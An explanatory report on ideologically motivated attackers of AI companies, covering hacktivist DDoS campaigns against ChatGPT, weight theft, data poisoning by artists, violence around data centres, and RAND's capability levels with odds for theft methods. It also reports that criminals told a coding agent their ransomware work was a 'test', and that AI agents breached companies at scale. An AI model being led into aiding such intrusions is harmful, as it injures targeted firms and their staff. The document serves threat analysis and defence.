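# Ideologically Motivated Attackers of AI: Hacktivists, Leakers and Saboteurs

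## Attackers driven by belief: who they are and what they want

Ideologically motivated attackers of AI target AI companies, AI models or the machines and buildings they rely on because of their beliefs, not for money or on a government's orders. The best known are hacktivists, people or groups who attack computer systems to make a political, religious or moral point. Others who may act on belief include an employee who publishes a secret model, a painter who alters her own pictures to spoil AI training, and a gunman who fires at a councillor's house over a data centre.

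### How belief shapes an attack

Security agencies usually sort attackers by motive. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Introduction to the Cyber Threat Environment* (2022) gives a typical list: states pursue geopolitical ends, criminals want money, hacktivists serve an ideology, and insiders (people with legitimate access, such as employees or contractors) act out of discontent. OASIS Open's *STIX v2.1 Errata 01* (2025), a standard format that security teams often use to exchange reports, puts hacktivists under "activist", meaning a supporter of a cause who tries to disrupt an organisation's business model or damage its image. It lists them separately from competitors, who copy trade secrets to gain ground in the market.

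Intel's security staff left motive out of the catalogue of attacker types they published in 2007, reasoning that the defence is the same whether the attacker wants fame or money. *Understanding Cyberthreat Motivations to Improve Defense* (Casey, 2015) explains why they changed their minds. A profit-driven gang takes what it can easily turn into cash, and someone who wants notoriety ignores anything the public won't notice. A spy can work quietly for years, while a vandal attacks conspicuously and soon loses interest. An ideological attacker, unlike a disgruntled ex-employee, may never have dealt with the target, so an AI company can have enemies who have never used its products.

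Most hacktivists also need an audience to succeed, whereas a criminal needs the victim to pay, a competitor needs its copying to go unnoticed, and a spy needs lasting access. *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025* (Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues, 2025), written for the EU's cybersecurity agency, covers 4,875 incidents in the European Union from July 2024 to June 2025 and attributes 79% of them to hacktivists. They nearly always used distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a service with traffic from many machines so that real users cannot reach it. These attacks seldom worked, and even the two most disruptive groups slowed or interrupted a website in only about 1.5% of theirs. Yet the number of claimed attacks kept rising through the year, which makes sense if hacktivists mainly want to be seen claiming them.

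The 79% figure needs caution because attackers announce a flood straight away, whereas espionage comes to light six months to more than four years later, as Boutemeur and colleagues point out. CERT-EU, which helps defend the EU's own institutions, found that espionage and prepositioning (gaining quiet access for later use) made up the largest share of the activity it recorded in 2025, at 38%. Hacktivists publicize their attacks the most, so any count that relies on public claims overstates their share.

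Believers vary a good deal in how much they will risk. A volunteer who lends a home computer to a DDoS campaign probably feels safe. Edward Snowden and Chelsea Manning gave American state secrets to the press, and Snowden ended up in exile and Manning in prison. Arrest means failure for a thief, but some believers can accept it, and a few may even welcome the trial as a platform for their cause.

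### Four families

People who attack AI out of belief fall into four groups based on what they want: political hacktivists, leakers, creators, and opponents of AI development.

Political hacktivists attack AI firms because they see them as symbols of a country or an economic order, or as parties to a war. They may have no opinion on AI itself. Anonymous Sudan, for example, claimed an attack on ChatGPT over OpenAI's alleged ties to Israel. News events often trigger these campaigns, as when hacktivists targeted Belgian websites after Belgium announced a billion euros in military aid for Ukraine. In *Beyond Misuse*, a study of AI as a source of political violence, Veilleux-Lepage (2026) warns that attackers who cannot reach military commanders could, by similar reasoning, target the cloud providers and AI contractors that serve armed forces. The British group Palestine Action has already applied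 this reasoning to the factories of Elbit Systems, an Israeli arms maker.

Leakers believe AI models should be freely available. They seek the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone with a copy can run the model. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download (open-weight models), while others guard them, which leakers think is wrong. The belief that information should be free is older than today's AI. The STIX Project's *MotivationVocab 1.1*, an earlier standard list of attackers' motives, includes "Information Freedom" alongside religion and the environment. Leakers of weights differ from whistleblowers, who release documents to inform the public, in that they want the public to have the model itself.

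Creators are artists, writers and website owners whose work AI developers collected for training without asking. They want to stop the collection, get paid for it, or spoil what the developers took. One method is data poisoning, which means altering or planting training data so that a model trained on it learns something wrong. Another is the crawler trap, a web page built to tie up automated data collectors or feed them useless data. Much of this happens on the creator's own property. A painter who alters her own picture before posting it, for example, hasn't entered anyone else's system and could fairly object to being called an attacker.

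The fourth family wants AI development slowed or stopped. It is very large if it includes everyone who only protests, and its attackers are a small fringe. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* notes that its members share no ideology; some fear for their jobs, while others object to surveillance or to the electricity and water that data centres use. Veilleux-Lepage sets apart those who fear that AI will end humanity, because they want to prevent a future harm rather than avenge a past one. Someone who believes that warning, and also believes that lawful options have run out, may look for a target whose loss would delay AI, whereas other attackers choose a target to send a message.

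Anti-technology extremists are at the far end of this group. They believe that modern technology must be destroyed, by violence if necessary. According to GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, they reason that technological civilisation depends on infrastructure, so removing enough of it could bring down the whole system. Such a saboteur's main aim is to shut a facility down, but publicity still matters. ICCT, a counter-terrorism institute in The Hague, reports that anarchist cells have claimed recent attacks and denounced the link between technology, research and war.

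These attackers have conflicting aims. If a leaker puts a model's weights online, copies spread to machines everywhere, and destroying a data centre cannot undo that. For the saboteur, this is close to the worst outcome. It is also bad for creators, because a model trained on their pictures now runs on strangers' computers, with no company to sue. People who fear extinction from AI therefore have good reason to want laboratories to have excellent security. A hacktivist who takes sides in a war may welcome AI if the side they support has it. "Anti-AI" is therefore a poor label for these attackers as a whole, and little can be inferred about the other groups from a rise in one.

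A single person can still fit more than one category. An AI researcher who comes to believe the work is catastrophically dangerous is especially hard to classify. Veilleux-Lepage compares this figure with Snowden and Manning but argues that the comparison may fail, because disclosure only makes sense to someone who expects the public to put things right in time. A researcher who has given up on that might turn to disruption instead. The argument is coherent, but Veilleux-Lepage knows of no disenchanted AI researcher who has committed or planned political violence. Several alarmed senior people have resigned.

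### The parts of an AI service and who aims at them

A developer starts by gathering huge quantities of text, images and other material as training data. Crawlers, programs that copy web pages automatically, collect much of it. Training then adjusts the model's weights, often billions of numbers, until the model predicts the data well. This happens in data centres, large buildings full of specialised chips that need a great deal of electricity and cooling. After training, the weights are stored on servers, and the public uses the model through an interface such as a website or an app. Users of a closed model can send requests and receive answers, but they have no access to the weights. The people involved include researchers, executives and contractors, as well as the local officials who decide whether a data centre may be built.

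| Part of the service | Who mainly aims at it | What they hope to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Creators | A model that learns badly, or collecting that costs more than it is worth |
| Model weights | Leakers | Copies that anyone can run |
| Public interface | Political hacktivists | An outage that people notice |
| Internal files and messages | Political hacktivists, and some who say they speak for creators | Embarrassment, by breaking in and publishing (a hack-and-leak) |
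| Data centres and their supplies | The violent or destructive fringe of AI's opponents | Delay, or a halt |
| Staff, executives, local officials | The violent fringe of AI's opponents | Fear, or punishment |

Insiders cut across the table, because a job can bring someone close to several of these parts at once.

Veilleux-Lepage uses the idea of an "accountability gap" to explain why people and buildings attract so much anger. When an algorithm turns down a benefits claim or software replaces a worker, nobody in particular made the decision, so people direct their anger at whoever and whatever is visible. A data centre has a known location, and the councillor who voted for it lives nearby. When executives hire guards, attackers may move on to people who have none. Veilleux-Lepage presents this as a theory drawn from historical parallels and does not claim to predict how often violence will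 occur. It fits the case of an Indianapolis councillor who supported a data centre in April 2026 and within a week had 13 bullets in his house and a note reading "No Data Centers" under the doormat.

The choice of target alone does not identify the attacker, because armies also attack data centres. The Nation's *Why Iran Is Attacking Data Centers* (2026) discussed such attacks during the war between Iran and the United States.

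### Why a stated motive is weak evidence

A manifesto is easy to fake, and states, criminals and lone people with other motives all have reason to fake one. They may hide behind a front persona, which is an invented activist identity. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced charges over two groups that use the messaging service Telegram to publicize their attacks, CyberArmyofRussia_Reborn (CARR) and NoName057(16). Prosecutors allege that Russian military intelligence founded, funded and directed CARR, and that its money paid for subscriptions to DDoS-for-hire services. They describe NoName as a covert project that the Russian state approved. The defendant, a Ukrainian woman, pleaded not guilty in both cases. Lawfare's *Dumb and Dumber* reports the US government's view that CARR let Russia deter hostile talk while concealing its own role.

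Some of NoName's helpers may have been sincere. According to the Justice Department, the group recruited volunteers around the world to run its software, published a daily leaderboard of the busiest, and paid the top performers in cryptocurrency. A single flood of traffic could therefore serve a state's plan while coming from some volunteers who acted out of patriotism and others who wanted a prize. Casey distinguishes a group's cause from a member's reason for taking part, and says defenders have to consider both. Intel's catalogue classes hacktivists as vandals, who mainly want to dominate others, whereas OASIS Open takes their cause at face value.

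Some groups with political messages also seek money, which makes it even harder to tell what drives them. Boutemeur and colleagues describe FunkSec, which mixed political messages with extortion, and CyberVolk, a pro-Russian hacktivist group that has used and promoted several strains of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. An apparent group can also be a front for one person. NullBulge, supposedly a band of hacktivists defending artists, turned out to be one man in California.

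Court filings are better evidence than a claim of responsibility, because prosecutors must be ready to prove what they write and the defence can contest it. They remain accusations until a court rules, and officials add their own interpretation of the motive. After a warehouse fire in Ontario, California, in April 2026, prosecutors alleged that the accused worker had filmed himself complaining about pay, while the US attorney spoke of "hostility to capitalism and corporations". Nobody has shown that the fire had anything to do with AI.

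Financial records and a person's earlier conduct are harder to fake than a slogan. Beliefs that someone recorded long before an attack, like the warnings of human extinction that investigators attribute to the man accused of the April 2026 attack on Sam Altman's home, are stronger evidence of motive than a statement posted afterwards by a previously unknown group. The results of attacks can also help show motive. NoName claimed more attacks than any other group in the EU but caused almost no confirmed outages, so Boutemeur and colleagues suspect an information operation.

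### From lawful protest to violence

Lawful protest includes marches, petitions, lawsuits, strikes, recall campaigns and harsh words. Most opposition to data centres is of this kind, and the Counter Extremism Project traces it to practical worries about electricity prices, water, noise and land. It can be very effective. Veilleux-Lepage cites a count by Data Center Watch, which tracks such disputes, of $98 billion in projects blocked or delayed between March and June 2025. A group can have radical aims and still protest lawfully. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, treats the campaigns PauseAI and Stop AI as expressions of real public concern, and it notes that Anti-Tech Revolution proposes legal and non-violent means of dismantling the entire technological system.

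People who practice civil disobedience break a law openly and without violence, and they normally stay to face arrest. Sitting down in an office doorway is the standard example.

Property damage is harm to things. Flooding a service, breaking into a network and stealing weights fit best at this level because they interfere with what belongs to someone else and injure nobody directly. A DDoS attack is a weak match for the "virtual sit-in" label that some hacktivists prefer. People at a sit-in show their faces and use their own bodies, while a DDoS attacker usually hides, often behind machines used without their owners' knowledge.

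Violence is force against people. Credible threats belong with it, as do shots into a home, even if everybody inside escapes unhurt.

Some acts fall between the levels. In July 2018 Greenpeace France crashed a drone shaped like Superman into a building at the Bugey nuclear plant to show how poor its security was, and a parliamentary inquiry took up the matter within days. The act was open and meant to hurt nobody, which puts it near civil disobedience, but flying an object into a nuclear site goes well beyond sitting in a doorway. Veilleux-Lepage thinks AI data centres may attract similar stunts.

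One dispute can also contain several levels. In Saline Township, Michigan, residents fought a data centre for OpenAI and Oracle, and the township board voted against rezoning the farmland. Construction went ahead after a settlement, and opponents began recall efforts, which are ordinary politics. The treasurer resigned in May over what she described as death threats, the Miami Herald reports. The sender of one message hoped board members would die of Lyme disease, which is vile but is a wish and may not legally be a threat.

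## How capable these attackers are

Almost anyone can send a threat, and a volunteer can help flood a target with traffic by running a program someone else wrote. Copying the weights of a closely guarded model is much harder and might take a professional team several months. RAND (2024), a US non-profit research organisation, put such differences on a common scale in *Securing AI Model Weights*. Its researchers interviewed 32 people, including government security staff, insider-threat specialists and employees of leading AI companies, about how thieves might copy a model and who could do it.

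### RAND's five levels

RAND rates an operation by its "operational capacity", from OC1 to OC5. An operation at any level can also do whatever operations at lower levels can.

| Level | People and skill | Time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional experience in security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists, and better hackers who attack at random |
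| OC2 | One broadly capable security specialist | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers, and capable groups on a low-priority job |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Famous criminal groups, well-funded terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | A hundred people from several professions, with a state's help | A year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-backed groups and many intelligence agencies |
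| OC5 | A thousand people whose knowledge is years ahead of published work | Years | Up to $1 billion | The few operations that matter most to the most capable states |

The levels describe operations, so the same group can appear at more than one level. A skilled group that puts little effort into a target is operating at OC2, even if it could reach a higher level with more effort. RAND treats the levels as thresholds along a continuum and acknowledges that combining money, staff, skill and access into one number loses a lot of information.

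RAND names no activist group in these definitions. Most hacktivists would belong at OC1 or OC2, because they are part-time volunteers with little money. OC3 requires ten times the people and a hundred times the budget of OC2, and few causes can raise that much for a computer intrusion. Terrorist organisations reach OC3 only if they are well resourced, which excludes a lone terrorist.

RAND puts insiders at OC3 alongside criminal syndicates because defending against either costs about the same, even though the defences only partly overlap. An unhappy researcher has far less money and hacking skill than a syndicate but may already have access to what the syndicate is trying to reach.

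### What the lowest three levels can manage

RAND listed 38 ways of getting closer to a model's weights, from deceiving staff to a military takeover of the building, and estimated how likely an attacker at each level would be to succeed. Counting up RAND's scores for the lowest three levels gives this picture:

| Estimated chance of success | Methods at OC1 | Methods at OC2 | Methods at OC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
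| Up to 20% | 28 | 23 | 9 |
| 20–40% | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| 40–60% | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 60–80% | 0 | 2 | 11 |
| Over 80% | 0 | 0 | 2 |

An amateur (OC1) has roughly even odds of success with only three methods: tricking an employee, using exposed login details, and attacking software that its owner failed to update. All three depend on a defender's mistake, but an OC3 attacker can succeed without one. The chance of finding and using a flaw that nobody else knows about is at most 20% at OC1, 20–40% at OC2 and 60–80% at OC3. Bribery and extortion have at most a 20% chance of success at OC1 and OC2, and a 60–80% chance at OC3. Armed break-ins have at most a 20% chance at all three levels.

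RAND's figures are for an average technology company with ordinary defences, so an attacker's odds should be worse against a laboratory that spends heavily on security. RAND also counted an attempt as a success if it brought the attacker a useful step closer to their goal, even if several steps remained. An attacker who needs three independent steps, each with a 50% chance of success, will complete all three one time in eight.

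Other features raise the true risk. Each score describes a single attempt, and popular targets attract many. If twenty amateurs each had a one-in-ten chance, and their attempts were independent, the chance that at least one got through would be about 88%. The real figure would be lower, because they would tend to try the same things and one repair could stop them all. RAND's scores also account for whether an attacker would be willing to take the risk. A believer who can accept prison may try things that a thief with the same skills would not, so the scores could be too low for the believer.

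RAND's estimates are also expert judgments, and it describes them as a rough centre of opinion, not a calculated average. The experts agreed more about OC1 to OC3 than about state attackers. They differed widely over physical intrusion and the use of human agents, but most saw insiders as a serious danger.

### Three attackers on the scale

A web developer who objects to an AI company and spends two weeks of evenings and a few hundred dollars attacking it would be at OC1. Against an ordinary company, she has a fair chance of getting into a staff mailbox or a marketing account, which might be enough for an embarrassing leak. To steal model weights, she would then have to widen her access, which RAND gives an amateur a 20–40% chance of doing, and get past whatever protects the weights. If she were a security professional with several weeks to spare, she would be at OC2, and her odds of deceiving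 an employee would rise to 60–80%. Her odds of succeeding through bribery or direct physical access would remain in the lowest band.

A skilled group of five is harder to place. Five experienced security engineers with $20,000 between them, each working ten hours a week for six months, would put in about seven and a half months of full-time labour. Ten professionals working full time over the same period, which is one reading of OC3, would put in sixty. The group is therefore more capable than OC2 but well short of OC3, and its odds should fall between the two columns. Its chance of finding an unknown flaw would then be somewhere between 20% and 80%, a range too wide to reassure a defender. Its odds of succeeding at bribery are probably near the bottom of the range, since money explains much of the difference between the columns. Such a group could plausibly take internal documents or source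 code from an ordinary technology company. Taking weights from a leading laboratory looks unlikely but possible.

A sympathetic employee counts as OC3, but not all of RAND's OC3 scores apply to employees. RAND scored each method for whichever OC3 attacker is best at it, and for tampering with a supplier's products that is probably a criminal syndicate. What an employee can do depends on the job. A recruiter can see salaries and offers, while a senior researcher may work with the weights every day. The largest models fill terabytes of storage, though, and RAND expects their size to make unauthorised copying easier to notice. Smaller models have leaked more easily, sometimes through trusted testers.

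The scale has no obvious place for an employee who helps the five engineers. RAND's outside teams start without any access to the organisation, and its insiders have access but few resources, whereas a partnership would have both. For a company worried about ideological attackers, this may be the most dangerous case below the level of a state. Shared belief could plausibly bring such a partnership about, since nobody would have to be paid.

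### Ideas are easier to take than weights

The methods used to build a model are much harder to contain than its weights, which are a large file that a company can lock away. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to algorithmic insights, meaning the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. It keeps the five levels of attacker and identifies 44 ways to acquire an insight, six of them specific to algorithmic insights.

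An insight can be a few lines of code or a couple of sentences. It may be in a document, a chat message or a researcher's head, and a stranger could pick it up from a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. The experts consulted for the study thought that even the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. Because a valuable idea can be this small, a company cannot assume that its most important ideas are the hardest to steal.

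This changes the assessment of weak attackers the most. In the 2024 study, amateurs had poor odds with nearly every method, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that experts judged several routes to insights feasible at every level, including OC1. These routes include deception, exposed login details and former employees, and they work mainly because people or procedures fail. The participants worried most about human sources, including staff who unintentionally reveal something at a conference or a party. The ranking reflects the informed opinion of only twenty experts.

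One recent case involves this sort of exposure, though it is not an ideological one. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that a former OpenAI engineer is accused of planting a recording device in a restricted conference room. The FBI is investigating whether the aim was to pass information to the Saudi government.

For most activists, however, a stolen insight is less useful than stolen weights. Anyone with enough computing power can run a copied model at once, but a training method is of little use to someone without the chips, data and engineers to apply it. An activist could publish the method, sell it or give it to a better-equipped organisation. Publishing it might suit a leaker, but it would make little sense for someone who wants to slow AI development.

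### The best intrusions on record

One of the strongest hacktivist operations was the February 2011 attack on HBGary Federal, an American security firm. Aaron Barr, who ran the firm, had told the *Financial Times* that month that he had identified leading members of Anonymous, a loose hacktivist movement. Within days, a handful of its members defaced the company's website, took over Barr's Twitter account and published tens of thousands of emails. The emails included plans to discredit WikiLeaks and its supporters, and Barr resigned by the end of the month.

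This operation took the people, time and money of an OC1 or OC2 attack. It succeeded against a firm that sold security expertise, but the firm had poor defences, and the attackers needed nothing that RAND would reserve for OC3. The case is better evidence of how some security companies protect their own systems than of the upper limit of hacktivist skill.

The attack on Hacking Team in July 2015 comes closer to that limit. Hacking Team was a Milan company that sold surveillance software to governments. Someone using the name Phineas Fisher, who had earlier attacked the rival spyware maker Gamma Group, published about 400 gigabytes of its internal data, including emails and the source code of its main product. Hacking Team's chief executive thought only a government or someone with enormous funds could have done it. Fisher later said that one person had done it in about 100 hours and had found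 a previously unknown flaw along the way.

If Fisher's account is true, the operation fits OC2 in staff and time, yet it included a feat that RAND gives attackers at that level only a 20–40% chance of achieving. It also reached the company's most valuable secret, which makes it the closest hacktivist precedent for stealing model weights. But the attacker is the only source for this account. Italian investigators closed their case in 2018 without establishing who Fisher was, so outsiders can't confirm that one person carried out the attack or rule out that Fisher was a front.

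The Belarusian Cyber Partisans have lasted longer than almost any comparable group. They formed in 2020, after Alexander Lukashenko claimed victory in a disputed presidential election and the police put down the protests that followed. In 2021 they stole a large amount of data from the Interior Ministry, including passport records and recordings of police phone calls. In January 2022 they disrupted the state railway's computers to protest against Russian troops moving through Belarus, and said they had left safety systems alone. The attack disrupted ticket sales, but it is unclear how much it delayed the troops, if at all. In July 2025 they and another group, Silent Crow, claimed an attack on the Russian airline Aeroflot, which cancelled dozens of flights. Russian prosecutors confirmed that hackers had caused the disruption. There is less evidence for the attackers' claims that they spent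 a year inside the network and destroyed thousands of servers.

This is probably OC3, or close to it. The group has operated for years and has attacked several large organisations, but it is small. In 2021 a spokesman said it had about 15 members, only three or four of whom did the hacking. It also had help that most hacktivists lack, as former Belarusian police officers had advised it on how the security services were organised, *MIT Technology Review* reported that year.

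Judging by these cases, the most capable hacktivists are somewhere in the lower part of OC3. They can take a company's source code, empty a ministry's databases or ground an airline's flights for a day. None of the three cases shows hacktivists defeating defences built to stop a state, and an AI laboratory with such defences would be a harder target than any of these victims.

Such operations are rare partly because few people have the necessary skill, and lawful work pays them well for it. They also take months of quiet work, which brings no publicity until the end and may bring none even then. A group that wants attention this week can get it with a DDoS attack and a boastful post, as most hacktivists in the EU figures for 2024–25 did.

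Each new recruit adds skill to a group but also increases the risk that someone will be careless or turn informant. The FBI arrested Hector Monsegur, one of the HBGary intruders, in June 2011, and he spent the following months helping it catch his associates. British courts later sentenced several of them for related attacks. The Cyber Partisans avoided being caught this way partly because many of their members live abroad and few Western police forces would help the government they oppose. A group attacking American AI companies from Europe or North America could not count on that protection.

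### What AI assistance has changed

All of this assumes that people do the work, but in 2026 criminals have increasingly handed parts of it to AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task over many steps. *Russian-Speaking Hackers Told Cursor AI It Was a 'Test'* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that the Aurora ransomware group used the agent in Cursor, a popular programming tool, against seven companies. Investigators documented 28 sessions in April and May. The criminals were already inside the companies' networks when they started using the agent, so the case shows that AI can speed up capable attackers' work but isn't evidence that it makes beginners capable.

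Other campaigns have been broader. Gambit Security found that AI agents had breached 27 companies and taken 600,000 credit card records (Ahmed, 2026, *Open-Source AI Agents Breach 27 Companies, Steal 600,000 Credit Card Records*). Yildirim cites a Reuters report that a single Chinese-speaking hacker used agents running on models from DeepSeek and Anthropic to target more than 1,200 business websites over several weeks, and got into more than 100. It is unclear how much data the hacker took.

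That last case is the most relevant to RAND's lower levels. One person attacked 1,200 sites with little regard for which attacks succeeded, an approach RAND calls "spray and pray" and places at OC1, yet about one attempt in twelve worked. AI made it easy to attack a very large number of sites. It is less clear whether AI helped the attacker break into any particular site, and none of these reports establishes how skilled the attackers were or what they would have achieved without AI.

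The difference matters for ideological attackers, who usually care about whom they hit. A card thief can profit from any 27 shops, but someone angry at one AI laboratory gains little from access to a hundred unrelated websites. A campaigner against the whole industry has many more possible targets, which could include small start-ups, suppliers, building contractors and the councils that approve data centres. Many of these have weak defences. None of the three cases shows an ideological motive, but ideological attackers could use the same tools.

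AI also makes RAND's levels harder to apply. RAND defines OC3 as an operation comparable to ten experienced professionals, so a lone activist whose AI agents could do the work of ten would count as OC3. In 2024, RAND marked some scores as likely to change very quickly, including those for deceiving staff and for attacks specific to AI systems. Those scores are now more than two years old and are the least reliable.

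### Cathedral and Anthropic

The clearest test of a leading AI company's defences came in October 2026. Cathedral, a cybersecurity start-up founded by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, announced that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. The agents entered through business software from outside suppliers and reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and staff messages. Yildirim reports that Anthropic confirmed the researchers had entered a limited set of its sales, human resources and IT systems. Anthropic said they had not reached source code, model weights or users' conversations with its models.

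According to Anthropic, Cathedral had spent several days before those 12 hours trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. Cathedral is also a professional firm, with $160 million from investors and a valuation of $1.4 billion. It was working under a programme in which Anthropic pays researchers who find flaws, so its staff had less to fear from the police than a hacktivist would. Anthropic says Cathedral broke the rules by not disclosing everything it did, while Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum.

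凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of the *Washington Post*'s reporting, adds that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral came forward, and that the company cut off access the same day. Anthropic found no sign that anyone else had used the same route. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's report for the *Post*. He thought the researchers had found a serious problem that many companies share, and that Anthropic could have managed its outside suppliers better.

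Anthropic's defences protected its model weights but not salaries, meeting transcripts and private messages, which are what a hacktivist needs for a hack-and-leak. 凤凰网 reports that some of the messages discussed advanced AI models, so an intruder might have picked up useful ideas without reaching the weights. Cathedral's success does not prove that a lone activist could do the same, but it does suggest that embarrassing a top AI company takes much less skill than stealing a model from it. AI agents may be further reducing the skill needed for such leaks.

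### Disruption, theft and physical harm

RAND's percentages apply only to theft. *Securing AI Model Weights* leaves out attacks that make a service unavailable or corrupt its training data, and its scores for physical intrusion are for obtaining the weights, which an arsonist doesn't need to do.

Disruption takes the least computing skill, and an OC1 attacker can attempt it by joining a campaign or renting a service. But even the most disruptive hacktivist groups in the EU figures seldom disrupted their targets effectively, and a large AI company can absorb a bigger flood of traffic than most of those targets. The Aeroflot attack did far more damage, but the attackers first had to get inside the network, which is much harder.

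Stealing the weights of a leading closed model is the hardest of the three for an outsider. The attacker must succeed at several steps in a row against defenders who expect the attempt, and an independent activist group would need to reach at least OC3 to have a realistic chance. It is much easier for an employee whose work already involves the weights.

Violence needs almost no technical skill, so the five levels are a poor guide to who can commit it. Whoever shot at the Indianapolis councillor's house did not need a security background. The main limits are whether a person is willing to hurt someone and whether anybody notices in time to stop them. An attacker with almost no resources can kill someone or burn down a building, but has no prospect of stopping AI development by force, because companies can keep copies of their models in several places and move work between data centres.

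## Flooding AI services with traffic

An online service can handle only so many requests at once. A denial-of-service attack pushes traffic past that limit, so real users wait, see error messages or get no response. The flood copies no data and usually breaks nothing, so the service recovers once the traffic stops or somebody filters it out.

### Two ways to overload a service

A network flood fills the target's connection with junk traffic. If a connection can carry 100 gigabits a second and 1,000 arrive, nine-tenths of the traffic doesn't get through, including about nine-tenths of what customers send.

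An application flood sends requests that resemble real ones, such as loading a page, logging in or running a search. It needs far less data because each request makes the target's servers do some work. It is also harder to filter because each request may look genuine. According to Krebs on Security (2024), the security firm CrowdStrike found that Anonymous Sudan, the group behind the best-documented campaign against ChatGPT, usually chose application floods. The group aimed them at APIs, the interfaces programs use to send requests to a service.

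Chatbots look unusually exposed to application floods because they have to work out each answer afresh, whereas a news site can prepare a page once and send out copies, often from a server near the reader. A chatbot produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token takes roughly two arithmetic operations for every weight the model uses. If a model uses 100 billion weights, a 500-token answer takes about 100 trillion operations on expensive chips, while sending the question takes almost no computing.

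In practice the imbalance is smaller, because most hostile requests never reach the model. The provider can check whether a request comes from a valid account, limit how many requests that account may make, and refuse the rest using little compute. A flood is therefore more likely to overload the systems that handle logins and route traffic than the model itself.

### Why most outages are short

Large providers spread their service over many data centres, which divide a worldwide flood between them. Many also pay a specialist such as Cloudflare to receive their traffic first and discard the junk. They counter application floods by limiting the rate of requests, requiring users to sign in, or testing whether a visitor is using a real browser.

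These measures can shut out real users. A limit strict enough to stop an attacker may also block a university where thousands of people share a few internet addresses. A surge of real users can also be hard to tell from an attack. The Stack notes that OpenAI's engineers mistook the rush of users at ChatGPT's launch for a DDoS attack.

Defenders usually gain the advantage as an attack goes on. Once engineers recognise a pattern in the hostile traffic, they can block it, and the attacker has to find a new pattern or new machines. Hosting companies can also disconnect the machines involved. Amazon said in 2024 that over 12 months it had asked more than 2,500 hosting providers and domain registrars to take down more than 80,000 hosts and domains.

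Targets with fewer resources can be disrupted for much longer. Anonymous Sudan's attacks on Kenya in July 2023 lasted more than a week, according to Peterson's *Affidavit* (2024), an FBI agent's sworn statement supporting an arrest warrant. The attacks reportedly massively disrupted government services, and the group also claimed to have targeted a large bank, ten university websites and seven hospitals.

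### Anonymous Sudan and ChatGPT

ChatGPT had two separate disruptions on 8 November 2023, which many accounts treat as one. The first began at 5:42 a.m. Pacific time and lasted 94 minutes. OpenAI later said that the servers directing its traffic had run out of memory that morning, when usage was far higher than on any previous day. So many of them failed that the rest could not handle the load, and engineers had to limit incoming traffic, restart the service and let users back gradually.

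The second outage began around midday and came and went until the following afternoon. That evening OpenAI blamed "an abnormal traffic pattern reflective of a DDoS attack" in *Periodic outages across ChatGPT and API* (2023). The company named no attacker, and it told CNN that no user information had been compromised (Kelly, *OpenAI says ChatGPT outages may be caused by targeted attack*).

Anonymous Sudan used Telegram to claim responsibility for the attack. In one post, it declared ChatGPT "completely dead now worldwide". In another, it promised to force OpenAI to admit that it was under a DDoS attack, as the group said it had done with Microsoft. The group evidently wanted both to cause an outage and to have OpenAI confirm the attack.

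The group gave four reasons for choosing OpenAI:

- OpenAI's dealings with Israel. The CyberWire's *Anonymous Sudan claims attacks on ChatGPT and Cloudflare* (2023) reports that the group cited the company's Israeli investments.
- The use of AI in weapons, which the group feared would help oppress Palestinians, according to TechStory.
- OpenAI's nationality. Cyber Daily quotes the group as saying that it was still targeting "any American company".
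- A bias in ChatGPT towards Israel and against Palestinians.

Only the complaints about weapons and bias concern AI itself, and the one about nationality would have justified attacking almost any large technology firm. The group also demanded that OpenAI dismiss its head of research platform. Cyber Daily reports that the group circulated a screenshot of a post from the employee's account that responded to a picture of bombed ruins in Gaza by urging the Israeli army on. The demand made a named person a target as well as the company, which is unusual in attacks that flood a service with traffic.

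ChatGPT failed again for about 40 minutes on the night of 13–14 December. Axios' *Anonymous Sudan hacking group sets sights on ChatGPT* (2023) reported that the group claimed responsibility during the outage and repeated its demand. Business Insider noted that OpenAI gave no reason for the failure.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) alleges that attacks on OpenAI's servers on 7 and 8 November significantly disrupted ChatGPT, but it lists none in December.

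| Outage | Length | OpenAI's explanation | What prosecutors allege |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 November, morning | 94 minutes | Traffic servers ran out of memory under record use | Attacks on 7–8 November |
| 8–9 November | On and off for about 25 hours | Traffic resembling a DDoS attack | Attacks on 7–8 November |
| 13–14 December | About 40 minutes | None given | No attack listed |

The intermittent trouble of 8–9 November has the strongest evidence of being an attack, because the group's claim, the company's statement and the charges all agree. Given the dates in the indictment, hostile traffic may have added to the load that morning, but record demand is enough to explain the failure. The December claim is plausible but unproven. Its absence from the indictment doesn't disprove it, since prosecutors were listing examples. Those examples included an attack on another AI service, Elon Musk's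 Grok, on 6 January 2024.

### A cause with a price list

Three days after the November attack on ChatGPT, the group's Telegram channel advertised access to an attack tool for $100 a day, $600 a week or $1,700 a month. The tool went by several names, including Skynet, Godzilla and InfraShutdown. It sent traffic from rented servers through other people's misconfigured machines, which hid its source. DDoS tools often rely on hacked home devices instead.

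Peterson tested the service in an undercover operation, with a cooperating witness who paid $600 for access. The service's records showed more than 35,000 attacks in about a year. That total can't be read as a count of political attacks, because the tool had more than 100 users, including paying customers with their own reasons for attacking people.

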